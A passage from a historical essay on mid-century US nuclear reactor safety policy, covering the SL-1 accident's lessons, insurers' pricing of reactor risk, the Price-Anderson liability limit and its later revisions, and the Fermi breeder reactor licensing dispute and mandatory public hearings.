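### From small reactors to large ones

People drew opposite conclusions from the SL-1 accident. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, which was in court trying to stop the Fermi plant, said thousands of people would have received too much radiation if SL-1 had been near a town. Others answered that the building had kept most of the radioactivity in, even though it had ordinary doors and walls mostly a quarter of an inch thick. This second account of SL-1 fit the facts better, but the accident still exposed 22 responders to between 3 and 27 roentgens of radiation. Three of them received more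 than the 25 roentgens that the emergency plan allowed for saving valuable property.

But neither side could simply scale up from SL-1 to a large power plant. SL-1 had produced about 930 megawatt-days of heat in total. The reactor in WASH-740 would have produced 90,000 in 180 days, almost a hundred times as much, and would have held a correspondingly larger stock of fission products. Just after shutdown, those products would still have given off about 35 megawatts of heat, compared with 0.2 for SL-1 after running at its rated power. That heat could threaten a containment for hours or days, whereas SL-1's thin walls were exposed to one brief burst of steam from a core that had cooled for eleven days.

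The AEC's confidence in commercial plants nonetheless owed a lot to small reactors. Walker and Wellock write that the record of its experimental reactors persuaded officials that they could hold the chance of an accident to "an acceptable calculated risk". These reactors showed how steam weakens a reaction, how bending fuel strengthens it, and how a misunderstood order can delay a shutdown, but they were poor evidence about whether emergency cooling would reach a large core in time or whether a containment would survive if that core melted.

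The ACRS saw part of this problem. After SL-1, it strongly supported SPERT and asked researchers for a way to build large reactors so that a surge in one part of the core could not spread. It wanted the destruction of more than a small part of the core to be "demonstrably impossible". A separate Idaho program, the Loss of Fluid Test, later grew out of SPERT to study what happened when a reactor lost its cooling water.

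For years SL-1 remained the main source of practical experience with a reactor emergency. C. Wayne Bills, who helped manage the recovery, said he averaged a call a month about it for more than twenty years. He recalled that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the people cleaning up quickly looked to SL-1 for ways to decontaminate the plant and measure the radiation.

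## What insurers would cover and the Price-Anderson Act

Most people who judged reactor safety in the mid-1950s worked for the AEC, advised it or hoped to build reactors. Insurers had less reason for optimism, because they would have to pay if the engineers were wrong. The amount they agreed to cover and the premium they asked are therefore useful evidence of how outsiders judged the risk.

While the government owned every reactor, it bore its own losses. The 1954 Act made private owners protect the government against any claims arising from the fuel it lent them. That year, Francis McCune of General Electric warned the Joint Committee that an accident might cost more than the entire assets of a contractor or an insurance company. He wanted companies to buy whatever insurance they could and the government to cover losses above that, though he admitted that this clashed with industry's demand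 for less government control. Congress put the matter off because no private reactor would run for years. When companies raised it again in 1955, Chet Holifield complained that, after campaigning so hard to be let in, they were "putting their big toe in the water" and asking for an incentive.

### The study group of 1955

By March 1955 the AEC had given security clearances to ten insurance executives, who studied its records, visited its facilities and talked to its officials. In a preliminary report that June, they said they could probably insure a reactor against damage the same way they insured a boiler. They were less sure about covering radioactive contamination of the plant and income lost while it was idle.

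The executives worried most about people and property beyond the plant's boundary. Claims might come from injured neighbors, from insurers that had paid to decontaminate nearby buildings, and from the employers of workers hurt in other factories. The executives wrote that the possible catastrophe was remote but "more serious than anything" industry had known.

The insurers also thought it "absolutely necessary" for the AEC to keep the ACRS, or a similar committee, and to require applicants to meet strict safety standards before getting a license. They did not offer to replace government review with their own inspections. Their judgment was not fully independent, because it rested on the AEC's data and partly on confidence in the ACRS.

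### Sixty million dollars a plant

In October 1955 the study group thought insurers could provide about $25 million of liability cover for each plant. Even a few of the largest companies together could not provide as much as the utilities wanted, so insurers formed pools in which many companies each took a small share of the risk. Three pools existed by May 1956. Stock companies, which shareholders own, formed two of them and expected to offer a combined total of about $50 million per plant. Each member of these two pools had to put up at least $25,000. Mutual companies, which policyholders own, formed the third and hoped to add $11 million to $15 million.

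Insurers offered a total of roughly $60 million to $65 million, at least four times the most they had ever offered another American industry, which Mazuzan and Walker put at $15 million. Holifield took the insurers' refusal to cover the whole loss as a sign that they lacked confidence, although the size of the offer could suggest the opposite.

Both interpretations leave out how insurance works. Insurers prefer many small policies to a few large ones, because the premiums from all of them can then cover the occasional loss, and in 1956 there were only a handful of reactors to insure. *More on Insurance and Catastrophic Events* (Solomon, Whipple and Okrent, 1978) explains that state regulators also usually limited each policy to a small percentage of a company's assets. The $60 million therefore reflects how much the insurers could afford to lose on one accident more than how likely they thought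 an accident was.

### What the premiums implied

The prices give a little more evidence about the odds of an accident. In February 1957 the pools quoted provisional annual premiums of $130,000 for Yankee and $250,000 for Dresden. A research reactor in Chicago would pay $59,000, almost half as much as Yankee, presumably in part because it was in a city. After the first million dollars of cover, further millions cost progressively less, but for a power reactor each cost at least $1,000 a year.

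An insurer charging $1,000 a year for $1 million of cover would break even if the chance of a full claim were 1 in 1,000 a year. The experts who gave figures for WASH-740 thought the chance of a major release outside the containment was at most 1 in 100,000. At that price, the insurers were charging as if the risk were at least a hundred times greater than the experts thought.

The insurers may not have believed this. A premium also has to cover expenses and the chance that the insurer has misjudged the risk. The pools promised to return a large part of the premiums after ten years if there were no sizable losses and the technology improved. Harold Price and Don Burrows, the AEC's controller, told the commissioners that the rates were high because insurers had no useful statistics. That seems the best explanation, and it means the premiums reflected the insurers' uncertainty as well as the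 danger.

Insuring against the worst accident was harder still. WASH-740 put its property damage at about $7 billion. The average annual loss from one reactor would be

$7 billion × 1/100,000 = $70,000

with the experts' highest odds of a major release, and

$7 billion × 1/1,000,000,000 = $7

with their lowest. Both figures are somewhat too high, because few major releases would happen in the worst possible weather. But an insurer could have defended a premium of $70,000 or of $7 by citing expert opinion. Even the larger sum was only about half of Yankee's quoted premium, so a utility might well have been able to pay it. The insurers could not tell what the right price was, and they could not have paid a $7 billion claim whatever they had charged.

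### Reactors without fuel

Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison, told the Joint Committee in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not delay his company's reactor at Indian Point. He expected insurers to learn enough about the hazards to find a solution within three or four years. By March 1956 he had changed his mind. He told a closed Joint Committee seminar that the company would build the reactor but would not fuel it until somebody solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even begin construction.

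The companies were asking for government help, so they had a reason to exaggerate. In January 1956, a panel appointed by the Joint Committee to study the industry's prospects concluded that a lack of insurance would not delay anyone for another two or three years. The panel called a federal program a "threat" to private enterprise. After Congress failed to pass a bill that summer, industry representatives assured Strauss that the delay would not hold up their reactors. But McCune told the Joint Committee in March 1957 that all of General Electric's civilian nuclear contracts let the company stop work if it could not get liability protection, and that without a law it would stop building Dresden.

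Philip Sporn, who ran the American Gas and Electric Corporation, explained that insurers needed experience with working reactors before they could judge the risk, but companies would not operate reactors without protection against a catastrophe.

### Choosing a limit

By the spring of 1956 most of those involved agreed that the government should act, but they disagreed about whether to cap what victims could recover and how high any cap should be.

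| Proposal | Who would pay above private insurance | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Sterling Cole, March 1956 | The company, up to the limit | Liability of twice the original cost of the plant |
| AEC, May 1956 | The government | None |
| Senator Clinton Anderson, May 1956 | The government, up to the limit, after which Congress could vote more | $500 million above private insurance |

Cole's limit depended on the plant's cost, although the damage from an accident would depend heavily on the population nearby. Some lawyers also doubted that the limit was constitutional.

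The AEC's staff considered several formulas, based on a reactor's power, its fission products or the surrounding population, and decided they were all arbitrary. They preferred an indemnity with no upper limit, a promise to pay any damages above the private insurance. This would compensate victims fully, and the AEC would not have to predict the size of an accident.

Anderson had run an insurance agency before entering politics, and he doubted that Congress would sign what he called "a blank check". James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested $500 million to him because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

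Libby's testimony then helped Anderson, who asked why $500 million would not be enough when the highest estimate of property damage was $200 million. Libby could only answer that he was not sure his figures were an upper limit. The AEC's later estimates went as high as $900 million and then $7 billion, but the Joint Committee kept its limit of $500 million both times. The number may have been politically sensible, but the committee did not base it on evidence.

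The commissioners still thought their own bill was better, but they accepted Anderson's. One of them, Harold Vance, told the Joint Committee that passing a bill that session mattered more than which bill it was.

### Defeat in 1956 and passage in 1957

The insurance bill failed in 1956 because of a dispute over who should build reactors. Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the AEC to build several large plants itself, under a bill sponsored by Holifield and Senator Albert Gore. The Eisenhower administration wanted to leave construction to private companies. On 24 July the House voted 203 to 191 to send the Gore-Holifield bill back to committee, which killed it. Democratic leaders then declined to bring up the insurance bill, which the administration wanted, before the session ended.

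Anderson and Representative Melvin Price reintroduced their bill in January 1957. In March, according to Holl and colleagues, Anderson warned Strauss that the bill would not advance until the administration cooperated more with the Joint Committee. Anderson added his own licensing reforms to the bill, including permanent legal status for the ACRS and mandatory public hearings. The AEC disliked the reforms but wanted the indemnity enough to accept them. The House had trouble keeping enough members in the chamber to debate the bill and passed it on a voice vote. Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on 2 September 1957.

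Under the Act, the owner of a large power reactor had to buy all the private liability insurance available, at first $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more for each accident. The combined $560 million was the most that victims could recover from everyone involved, including the companies that had designed the plant or supplied its parts. If claims exceeded that amount, victims would share the money in proportion to their losses unless Congress added to it. After an accident that caused $7 billion in losses, they would have received eight cents for each dollar lost.

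Congress offered this protection to reactors licensed over the next ten years, and it lasted for the life of the license. The Act set the government's fee at $30 a year per thermal megawatt, though the AEC could charge less for class 104 reactors such as Yankee. At the full rate, Yankee would have paid $11,760 a year for its initial 392 thermal megawatts. That is about $24 per million dollars of cover, compared with the insurers' minimum of $1,000.

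Whether the fee was a subsidy depended on the odds of a severe accident, which nobody knew. At the WASH-740 experts' highest odds, 1 in 100,000 a year, the government's $500 million promise would have cost an average of $5,000 a year, and the full fee was more than twice that. At the insurers' minimum rate, the promise would have cost $500,000 a year, which makes the fee look like a large subsidy. But the government's layer of cover should have been cheaper than the insurers', because fewer accidents would be bad enough to reach it.

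### Holifield's objection

Holifield was the only member of the Joint Committee to dissent in either 1956 or 1957. He supported nuclear power but wanted the early reactors on isolated government sites until engineers knew more. In 1956 he argued that the bill would encourage companies to take undue risks with public safety, and cited the refusal of "hardheaded insurance companies" to provide full cover. In 1957 he called the bill a substantial subsidy that its supporters had disguised as protection for the public. He also proposed barring the AEC from licensing a reactor if the ACRS gave an adverse report, but the House overwhelmingly rejected the proposal.

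The insurers' refusal only weakly supported his argument, since they could not have covered a multibillion-dollar loss from any industry. His case for remote sites was stronger, because distance would reduce the number of people harmed in an accident, whereas insurance would pay them afterward. Distance would also protect people whether or not anyone had estimated the odds correctly.

### The argument over subsidy

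Later critics developed Holifield's two complaints. The first, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) summarizes it, is that the liability limit spares the industry part of the cost of the worst accidents and so makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. The second is that a company that will not bear the full cost of an accident may spend too little on preventing one, a problem economists call moral hazard. An article from the reference publisher EBSCO adds the complaint that the Act protects plant owners even when they have been negligent.

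Solomon and colleagues replied to both. They accepted that the Act did not give utilities adequate incentives for safety, but thought this hardly mattered because a bad accident would ruin the utility's own plant. They put that loss at about $800 million after insurance, plus $200,000 a day for replacement electricity. Repealing the Act would not produce accurate premiums, since there had been too few accidents to calculate them from.

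They also argued that liability in other dangerous industries was limited in practice, because no company can pay more than its insurance and assets. They estimated liability for an airliner crash into a full stadium at $20.3 billion, more than the combined assets of the twenty largest American airlines and the ten largest aircraft manufacturers. The collapse of a large dam could cost far more. They concluded that "no insurance method now in use fully protects the public".

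Victims of a nuclear accident also had an advantage, because by then the reactor's operator had to pay them without proof that it was at fault. When the Baldwin Hills dam in Los Angeles collapsed in 1963, the city water department's insurers blamed oil drilling, and the oil companies denied responsibility. Nobody paid the victims until the state passed an emergency law.

This is a good defense of the Act as a way of compensating people, but it is less convincing about safety. An airline that destroyed a stadium would probably go bankrupt, but under the Act a utility that lost its plant could keep whatever else it owned. The reactor's manufacturer, which made many of the decisions about safety, would not lose the plant or a lawsuit, though it would probably lose future orders. Whipple, one of the three authors, worked for the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund.

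Supporters point instead to the Act's record. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* says that the Act has benefited the public at minimal cost to taxpayers. The cost has been minimal so far because no accident's claims have exceeded the private insurance. But a guarantee can be valuable to a company even if nobody ever claims on it, and the lack of claims does not show how much a private insurer would have charged for it.

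### Duke Power

An environmental group, a labor union, and people living near two plants that the Duke Power Company was building in the Carolinas challenged the liability limit in court. In 1977 James McMillan, a federal judge in Charlotte, ruled the limit unconstitutional. He wrote that Congress had decided nuclear power would benefit all of society but had placed the cost on an "arbitrarily chosen segment of society", the people an accident would injure.

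The Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), with no justice dissenting from the result. It first held that the residents could sue even though no accident had happened. The plants would affect them even in normal operation, for instance by warming nearby lakes, and there was a substantial likelihood that Duke could not complete the plants without the Act. The industry's long insistence that it needed protection supported this second finding.

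The justices then asked only whether Congress had acted rationally. They accepted that any limit would be arbitrary in a sense, because the risks were uncertain. They thought $560 million was reasonable given the low estimated chance of a larger loss and Congress's commitment to act if one occurred. They also thought the exchange was fair to victims, who gave up the right to unlimited damages but would not have to prove fault or hope that the company could pay. On moral hazard, the Court pointed out that the Act did not weaken safety licensing and that the utility might suffer the largest loss. The ruling established that Congress could set a limit, but not that the limit was high enough or that the estimates of risk were right.

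### From government money to industry money

By the time of the ruling, Congress had begun to shift the cost to the industry. In 1975 it added retrospective premiums, which reactor owners pay only after an accident. If the damage exceeded the private insurance, which had grown to $140 million by 1978, every owner would pay between $2 million and $5 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. That would raise $130 million to $325 million, and the government would cover the rest up to the $560 million limit. Once the private insurance and the premiums together passed $560 million, the limit would rise with them.

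This arrangement still applies in 2026, with much larger sums. The latest figures in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* date from July 2025:

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | A pool of insurers |
| Retrospective premiums | Up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in all | All owners of large reactors |
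| Surcharge | Up to 5 percent more, about $7.9 million per reactor | The same owners |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Not set in advance | Congress would decide |

A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for $500 million of private insurance. In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2065.

Reactor owners would pay the $15 billion only after an accident. They need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The largest test of the system so far, the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, required none of this money. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the cover then available.

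A worse accident could still exceed the limit. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that the limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

The 1957 arrangement also still applies to reactors below 100 electric megawatts. Their owners need at most $74 million of private insurance and pay no retrospective premiums. The federal government covers damage above the required insurance up to a total of $560 million, the same nominal figure as in 1957. This matters for new plants because NuScale's latest design uses 77-megawatt reactors.

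Investors still worry about liability for a nuclear accident. In March 2026 Japan agreed to help pay for a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. By July the deal had stalled because Japanese lenders feared they might be liable for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. American officials had told the lenders they would not be liable, but had not put the promise in writing.

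## The Fermi reactor dispute and mandatory public hearings

The 1957 law that indemnified reactor owners also required a public hearing on every power reactor. Senator Anderson had added the hearings because of a dispute over one plant, the Fermi reactor, which the Power Reactor Development Company wanted to build on the Michigan shore of Lake Erie. The AEC's expert advisers would not vouch for the reactor, but the AEC wanted it built.

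### A fast breeder between Detroit and Toledo

Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, headed the company, a consortium of utilities and equipment makers. Its plant at Lagoona Beach was to produce 100 megawatts of electricity. The site was about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo and seven miles from Monroe, a city of 20,000.

The reactor would have no moderator, so most of its neutrons would stay fast. Some would leave the core and turn uranium 238 in a surrounding blanket into plutonium. According to the Supreme Court, the reactor would make about 1.2 times as much fissionable material as it consumed. Liquid sodium would cool the reactor. Sodium carries heat well and boils at a high temperature, so the system could run at low pressure, but it burns in air and can explode in water. The designers therefore put a second loop of sodium between the radioactive sodium and the steam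 generators, so that any water that leaked in would react with sodium that was not radioactive.

The company's engineers met an ACRS subcommittee in March 1955, ten months before they applied for a permit. The subcommittee, led by the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks, accepted the site but urged more experiments. The full committee was more cautious that June. The company had based its safety case on calculations, and the members wanted experiments to confirm them before anyone recommended running the reactor so close to a populated area. In November, part of the core melted in EBR-I, the small breeder reactor in Idaho, after the chain reaction grew stronger as the core heated up.

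The company applied in January 1956. In March Wayne Jens, a physicist on its team, described hypothetical accidents to the subcommittee. In one, the sodium boiled out of the core and the blanket squeezed the fuel together, releasing as much energy as five tons of TNT. In another, some of the fuel melted and formed a critical mass at the bottom of the reactor, and then the rest of the core fell on top. Jens had not yet calculated how much energy that would release. Mazuzan and Walker report that the subcommittee thought nobody could make an informed judgment of the reactor without more study of such accidents.

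The Supreme Court later described a containment that could withstand an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, larger than any expert witness thought at all likely. That is a tenth of Jens's figure, though the two are not directly comparable because Jens calculated the total energy, only part of which would act as a blast. Still, the gap suggests how much the safety case depended on which accidents the experts found believable.

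### The letter of 6 June 1956

The ACRS met in Chicago on 3 June, and three days later McCullough sent the committee's opinion to the AEC. The members knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but they had "insufficient information" to be sure that it could run there without danger to the public. They doubted that researchers could get that information before the plant was due to start, in 1959 or 1960, unless the AEC expanded its own breeder program. They found it "impossible to say" whether even a larger program would produce the information in time.

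The committee wanted a clear demonstration that the instability seen in EBR-I could not occur in the new design. It also wanted experiments to show that falling pieces of a damaged core could not suddenly form a critical mass, and that a meltdown would not break the containment. The AEC was planning a larger experimental breeder, EBR-II, which would produce 15 megawatts of electricity. If the containment research did not give enough assurance, the committee wanted the AEC to turn EBR-II into a true prototype of the Fermi reactor.

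Brooks told the AEC's staff that the letter was a compromise. The members agreed on the wording but differed on how likely the experiments were to settle the matter. Brooks said he was about 95 percent confident that they would, while some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50 percent. Some wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard, and the commissioners should then decide what chance of an accident to accept given the program's national importance.

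In another letter that summer, Brooks gave what he considered the one serious safety argument against licensing the plant. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, many of which arose from "matters of apparently trivial detail". Experiments could answer the questions engineers had already thought to ask, but only a prototype was likely to reveal the ones they had missed. He added that singling out this reactor was probably unfair, because the same was true of every industrial program. Brooks was one of the optimists on the committee, so dislike of the project is unlikely to explain his warning.

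### A permit and a withheld report

On 28 June a House subcommittee chairman accused Strauss of letting American nuclear power fall behind. Strauss publicly replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend. His agency had not yet approved the reactor. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray argued for more research money before the same subcommittee and read out the conclusions of the ACRS letter in support. He also told Anderson about the letter.

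Anderson asked the AEC for the whole letter. Price and Kenneth Fields, the general manager, objected that it was internal advice on a pending case and that outsiders would misread it without knowing the discussions around it. The AEC sent it but asked him to keep it "administratively confidential", and Anderson sent it back. Fields also refused to give the letter to Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams.

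In October the commissioners learned that Price had given the company a copy of the letter in mid-June. The company had been able to read the experts' doubts for almost four months, while the state's governor and the people living near the site could not. The AEC then released the letter and told the Joint Committee that its request for confidentiality "was a mistake". The argument that secrecy protected frank advice had some merit, but it was hard to defend once the company had the advice.

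By then the AEC had issued the permit. In July the company had added many of the recommended experiments to its application, and Price's staff concluded that the company could solve the problems before the plant ran. At the commissioners' meeting on 1 August, Price said that everyone agreed on the known problems and differed only in how optimistic they were about solving them.

Murray opposed the permit because the ACRS had not changed its opinion. Harold Vance supported it, but he admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily let a company build until reasonable safety requirements had been met. "It may be some time before reasonable assurance can be obtained," he said, adding that waiting might delay a very important program. This argument was awkward because the AEC's own rule required enough information for "reasonable assurance" before it could issue even a conditional permit. The AEC approved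 the permit by three votes to one. Murray asked the other commissioners to mention in the press release that the decision was not unanimous, and they refused.

McCullough did not think the AEC had overruled his committee. A week later, he told its members that the permit was "temporarily a happy solution" because the AEC clearly intended to tie its breeder research to the project. Anderson disagreed and accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings, and Chet Holifield called Strauss "reckless and arrogant". The AEC had issued its two previous power reactor permits by the same private procedure without controversy, but those were for water-cooled reactors, which the experts understood better.

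### The unions' challenge

On 31 August, three unions of auto, electrical and paper workers, with many members around Detroit and Toledo, asked the AEC for a hearing. It was the first such request the AEC had received. Anderson had suggested the request to Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers, and the Joint Committee's staff director had offered informal technical help.

The unions had political motives too, although they took their main safety argument from the AEC's own advisers. The unions wanted the government to build reactors, and one of Reuther's advisers wrote privately that the time was "ripe to expose" the permit as proof that Strauss would relax safety rules to favor private enterprise. Reuther said publicly that the unions would approve of the plant if it proved safe.

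The hearing opened in Washington on 8 January 1957 and ran on and off until 7 August. The AEC was reviewing its own decision, so it borrowed a hearing examiner from the Federal Communications Commission. It also set up a separate staff group to present any facts the other parties left out. But it refused to suspend the permit, and the company kept building.

The unions had trouble preparing their case. In December Price had told AEC employees not to testify voluntarily except for the agency, and had warned consultants that testifying might break conflict-of-interest laws. Fields later said the warning applied only to matters on which the consultants had worked for the AEC, but this clarification came too late, and no atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions. The unions also asked for 73 secret documents. The AEC refused to show them to lawyers without security clearance, but it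 reviewed them and released 58 in full or in part.

The physicist Hans Bethe, testifying for the company, proposed a way to find an instability before it became dangerous. Operators would vary the chain reaction slightly in a regular rhythm at low power and measure the response. He said tests at 50 to 100 thermal megawatts could predict an instability that would appear only at 300. Manson Benedict, one of the more cautious ACRS members, accepted the principle but wanted the AEC to find the cause of the trouble in EBR-I, and to show that the method worked on fast reactors, before anyone tried it near Detroit.

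Benjamin Sigal, the unions' lawyer, asked four ACRS members whether they still agreed with the June 1956 letter. All four did, though they said research had progressed. Sigal also questioned whether the company could pay for the plant. Ernest Acker, who chaired the company's finance committee, estimated the cost at $43.2 million. Under questioning, he acknowledged that member companies could leave at any time. The AEC considered this a safety question as well.

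Midway through the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help. The two sides had begun negotiating it before the dispute, and it did not guarantee a license. But Reuther told the Joint Committee that the AEC had prejudged the case. The committee refused to authorize the money and approved $1.5 million for general breeder research instead.

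The commissioners did not issue their first decision until December 1958. Vance was the only original voter who took part. They kept the permit in force but required the company to report on its safety research every three months and on its finances every six. In their final decision, in May 1959, they found "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the reactor safely, but only "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit".

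### One safety finding or two

The unions argued that this phrase showed the AEC was less sure of the reactor's safety than the law required. They said the AEC had to be just as sure before construction as before operation. In June 1960 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. It also ruled that the AEC needed "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor so close to so many people. The ruling would have stopped construction within fifteen days, and it threatened the permits of other plants, but the company won a stay while it appealed.

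The Supreme Court reversed the ruling on 12 June 1961 by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress had intended the AEC to decide in steps. The first finding concerned a "general type" of reactor and rested on incomplete information. The second, made before operation, concerned the final design and had to be definite. He thought this made sense for a fast-changing technology, because engineers might solve a problem "in the very process of construction itself". The AEC had used the same procedure for nine experimental power reactors, and the Joint Committee knew about it and had never proposed changing it. Brennan also found nothing in the law about "compelling reasons".

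The unions feared that the AEC would find it hard to turn down a finished plant. Brennan replied that the law forbade the AEC from considering the company's investment, and that the company had accepted the risk of losing it. Before the plant could run, the company would have to submit a full hazards report, the ACRS would have to report publicly, and the unions could ask to be heard. The company would then have to raise the reactor's power in stages.

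Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, thought the law required the AEC to settle the safety question before construction. He warned that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the "momentum" would favor the company over the public, partly because no agency wanted to be "the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Douglas also quoted the AEC's finding that it had "not been positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant release.

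Brennan had the better reading of the law. In 1954 industry witnesses complained that the bill would let a company spend a fortune on a reactor and then be refused a license, and Congress left that part of the bill unchanged. But his main answer to Douglas's point about human behavior was that he would not assume the AEC would break the rules. An official can follow every rule and still interpret doubtful evidence more generously once a plant exists. Douglas gave no example of this, though so few plants had been finished that there was little evidence to cite.

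The ruling did not settle whether the reactor was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, had told Anderson that courts had no power to second-guess the AEC on such questions. He accepted that this left the agency free to make mistakes "which no one else can correct".

### The fuel melts

The Fermi reactor sustained its first chain reaction in August 1963. On 5 October 1966, some of the fuel overheated while the operators were raising the power, which was still far below its full level. Radiation alarms sounded in the containment building, and the operators shut the reactor down. Fuel in two of the 105 assemblies had partly melted. Fission products contaminated the sodium coolant and the gas above it, but no harmful amount escaped from the plant.

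Investigators took many months to find the cause. A sheet of zirconium had come loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium into the damaged assemblies. The designers had added such sheets late in the project as an extra safety feature, in case molten fuel ever fell that far. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed for good two years later.

The ACRS had foreseen in 1956 that the fuel might melt, but its letter focused on an unstable chain reaction and did not mention a loose piece of metal. Brooks's warning about trivial details described the accident much better, but his remedy might not have prevented it. A prototype would have revealed the fault only if it had contained the same sheets, and EBR-II was a different design that did not generate electricity until 1964, a year after Fermi's first chain reaction.

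The accident also did not prove that the reactor's supporters were right to trust the containment. The power was low and the damage stopped at two assemblies, so the building never had to withstand the explosions Jens had imagined. Raising the power in stages, which Brennan had counted among the safeguards, did limit the heat and the fission products in the core at the time of the accident.

### The staff study of 1957

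While the unions prepared their case in the autumn of 1956, Anderson had the Joint Committee's staff study how the AEC licensed reactors. David Toll, a staff lawyer, examined whether every application should have a public hearing, whether the AEC should publish all its safety reports, and whether a separate agency should do the licensing.

The AEC opposed all three ideas. Price thought hearings would waste time on formalities. He also expected experts to write less candidly if they knew the public would read their reports. Willard Libby feared that good people would refuse to serve on the ACRS. William Mitchell, the general counsel, wanted the AEC to decide which cases deserved a hearing. He warned that once Congress required hearings, the rule would be hard to repeal even if it stopped being useful.

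Vance came to oppose withholding the reports. He told his colleagues that many Americans thought the AEC unnecessarily secretive, and that without the reports the public would have to "rely solely on the AEC" for a judgment on safety. McCullough opposed giving past reports to the Joint Committee. When he telephoned the ACRS's members, they agreed to share the reports, but most did not want the practice to become routine.

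In December 1956 the AEC tried to head off a new law by changing its procedures. It would announce that it intended to issue a permit, publish the staff's reasons, and give people fifteen days to ask for a hearing. This was an improvement, since the unions had been able to object only after the permit was issued. Mazuzan and Walker think the AEC would probably have kept its old procedures if the Joint Committee had not been investigating them.

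Toll's study came out in the spring of 1957. He made no formal recommendations but leaned toward publishing the reports and requiring hearings. Lawyers at a University of Michigan workshop, most of them connected with the industry, had also recommended hearings on all power reactors while the technology was still developing. Toll largely sided with the AEC against a separate agency, which the AEC had argued would struggle to recruit experts and would lose daily contact with the laboratories. He thought the case for separation would be stronger once nuclear power was commercial.

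Anderson's bill followed the study closely, and Congress passed its main provisions that summer as part of the Price-Anderson Act. The act required the AEC to hold a hearing on every application to license a power reactor or large test reactor, whether or not anyone objected. It also made the ACRS's reports public.

Price's fear about candor is hard to test, because nobody can tell what the committee's members would have written in private. However, they continued to criticize applicants, and objected to the Piqua site a year after the law passed.

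### Hearings without an opponent

In most cases, unlike Fermi, nobody came to oppose the plant, and the AEC's staff had decided to support it by the time of the hearing. The company and the staff then both gave evidence in favor of the license. A hearing officer questioned them and wrote a decision, which the commissioners could review. Because a construction permit legally counted as a license, a plant needed one hearing before construction and another before operation. Some changes also required a hearing, such as the one Yankee went through in June 1961 to raise its power.

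In 1961 both the Joint Committee's staff and the AEC studied the process and found it too much like a trial. The officer in charge was usually a lawyer, who had to judge reactor physics alone. The rules also kept the commissioners from talking freely about a case with the staff members who knew it best. Such rules stop one side in a dispute from influencing the judge in private, so they are less useful when everyone at the hearing agrees.

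In August 1962, Congress changed the law to let the AEC replace the single hearing officer with a three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. Two members had technical training and one had experience of running hearings. The AEC still had to hold a hearing before construction. Before operation, it had to give thirty days' notice but hold a hearing only if someone whose interests were affected asked for one. Walker and Wellock explain that the AEC later let the boards decide cases but kept the right to review their rulings.

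The change saved time, but it required a hearing only at the stage when reviewers knew least about the design. The company had also invested least at that stage, so by Douglas's reasoning a refusal would be easiest then. Once the final design was ready and the money was spent, the public would get a hearing only if somebody asked for one.

Technical members could not make up for missing standards. Local groups opposed a research reactor at Columbia University in Manhattan. According to *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the board reviewing the reactor declined to say whether an accident there would endanger the public. The AEC had no criteria for deciding this, and the members did not want to rely on their "own personal views" of how much protection people deserved. The AEC's appeal board overruled them and let the university run the reactor. When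 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 1974, Douglas dissented and traced the dispute back to the Fermi ruling.

### What the hearings added

The hearings' direct effect on safety seems to have been small. The seven-month Fermi hearing led to regular progress reports but no known change in the design, and it did not prevent the accident. The ACRS had already identified the main problems in private, and the unions mostly repeated its questions in public. Hearings may still have made applicants and staff more careful, because they knew they would have to defend their work, but that effect is hard to measure.

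The hearings did much more for openness. The Fermi case brought sworn testimony from leading reactor experts, 58 formerly secret documents, and a record of more than 4,000 pages. Even the uncontested Yankee hearing was useful, because the decision recorded the company's admission that part of its accident analysis had been wrong. But few people followed the evidence. Reporters crowded into the first day of the Fermi hearing, and by August hardly any outside observers were left.

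The Fermi dispute lasted almost five years, from the unions' petition to the Supreme Court's ruling, but the company kept building throughout. The AEC's own slowness accounted for much of that time. It took sixteen months after the hearing closed to reach a first decision, partly because of illness and changes among the commissioners. Uncontested hearings took up some of the applicants' and staff's time in every case and achieved less than contested ones. The 1962 compromise was therefore reasonable, though Congress could have kept one mandatory hearing on the finished design instead of the early plans.

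### The requirement in 2026

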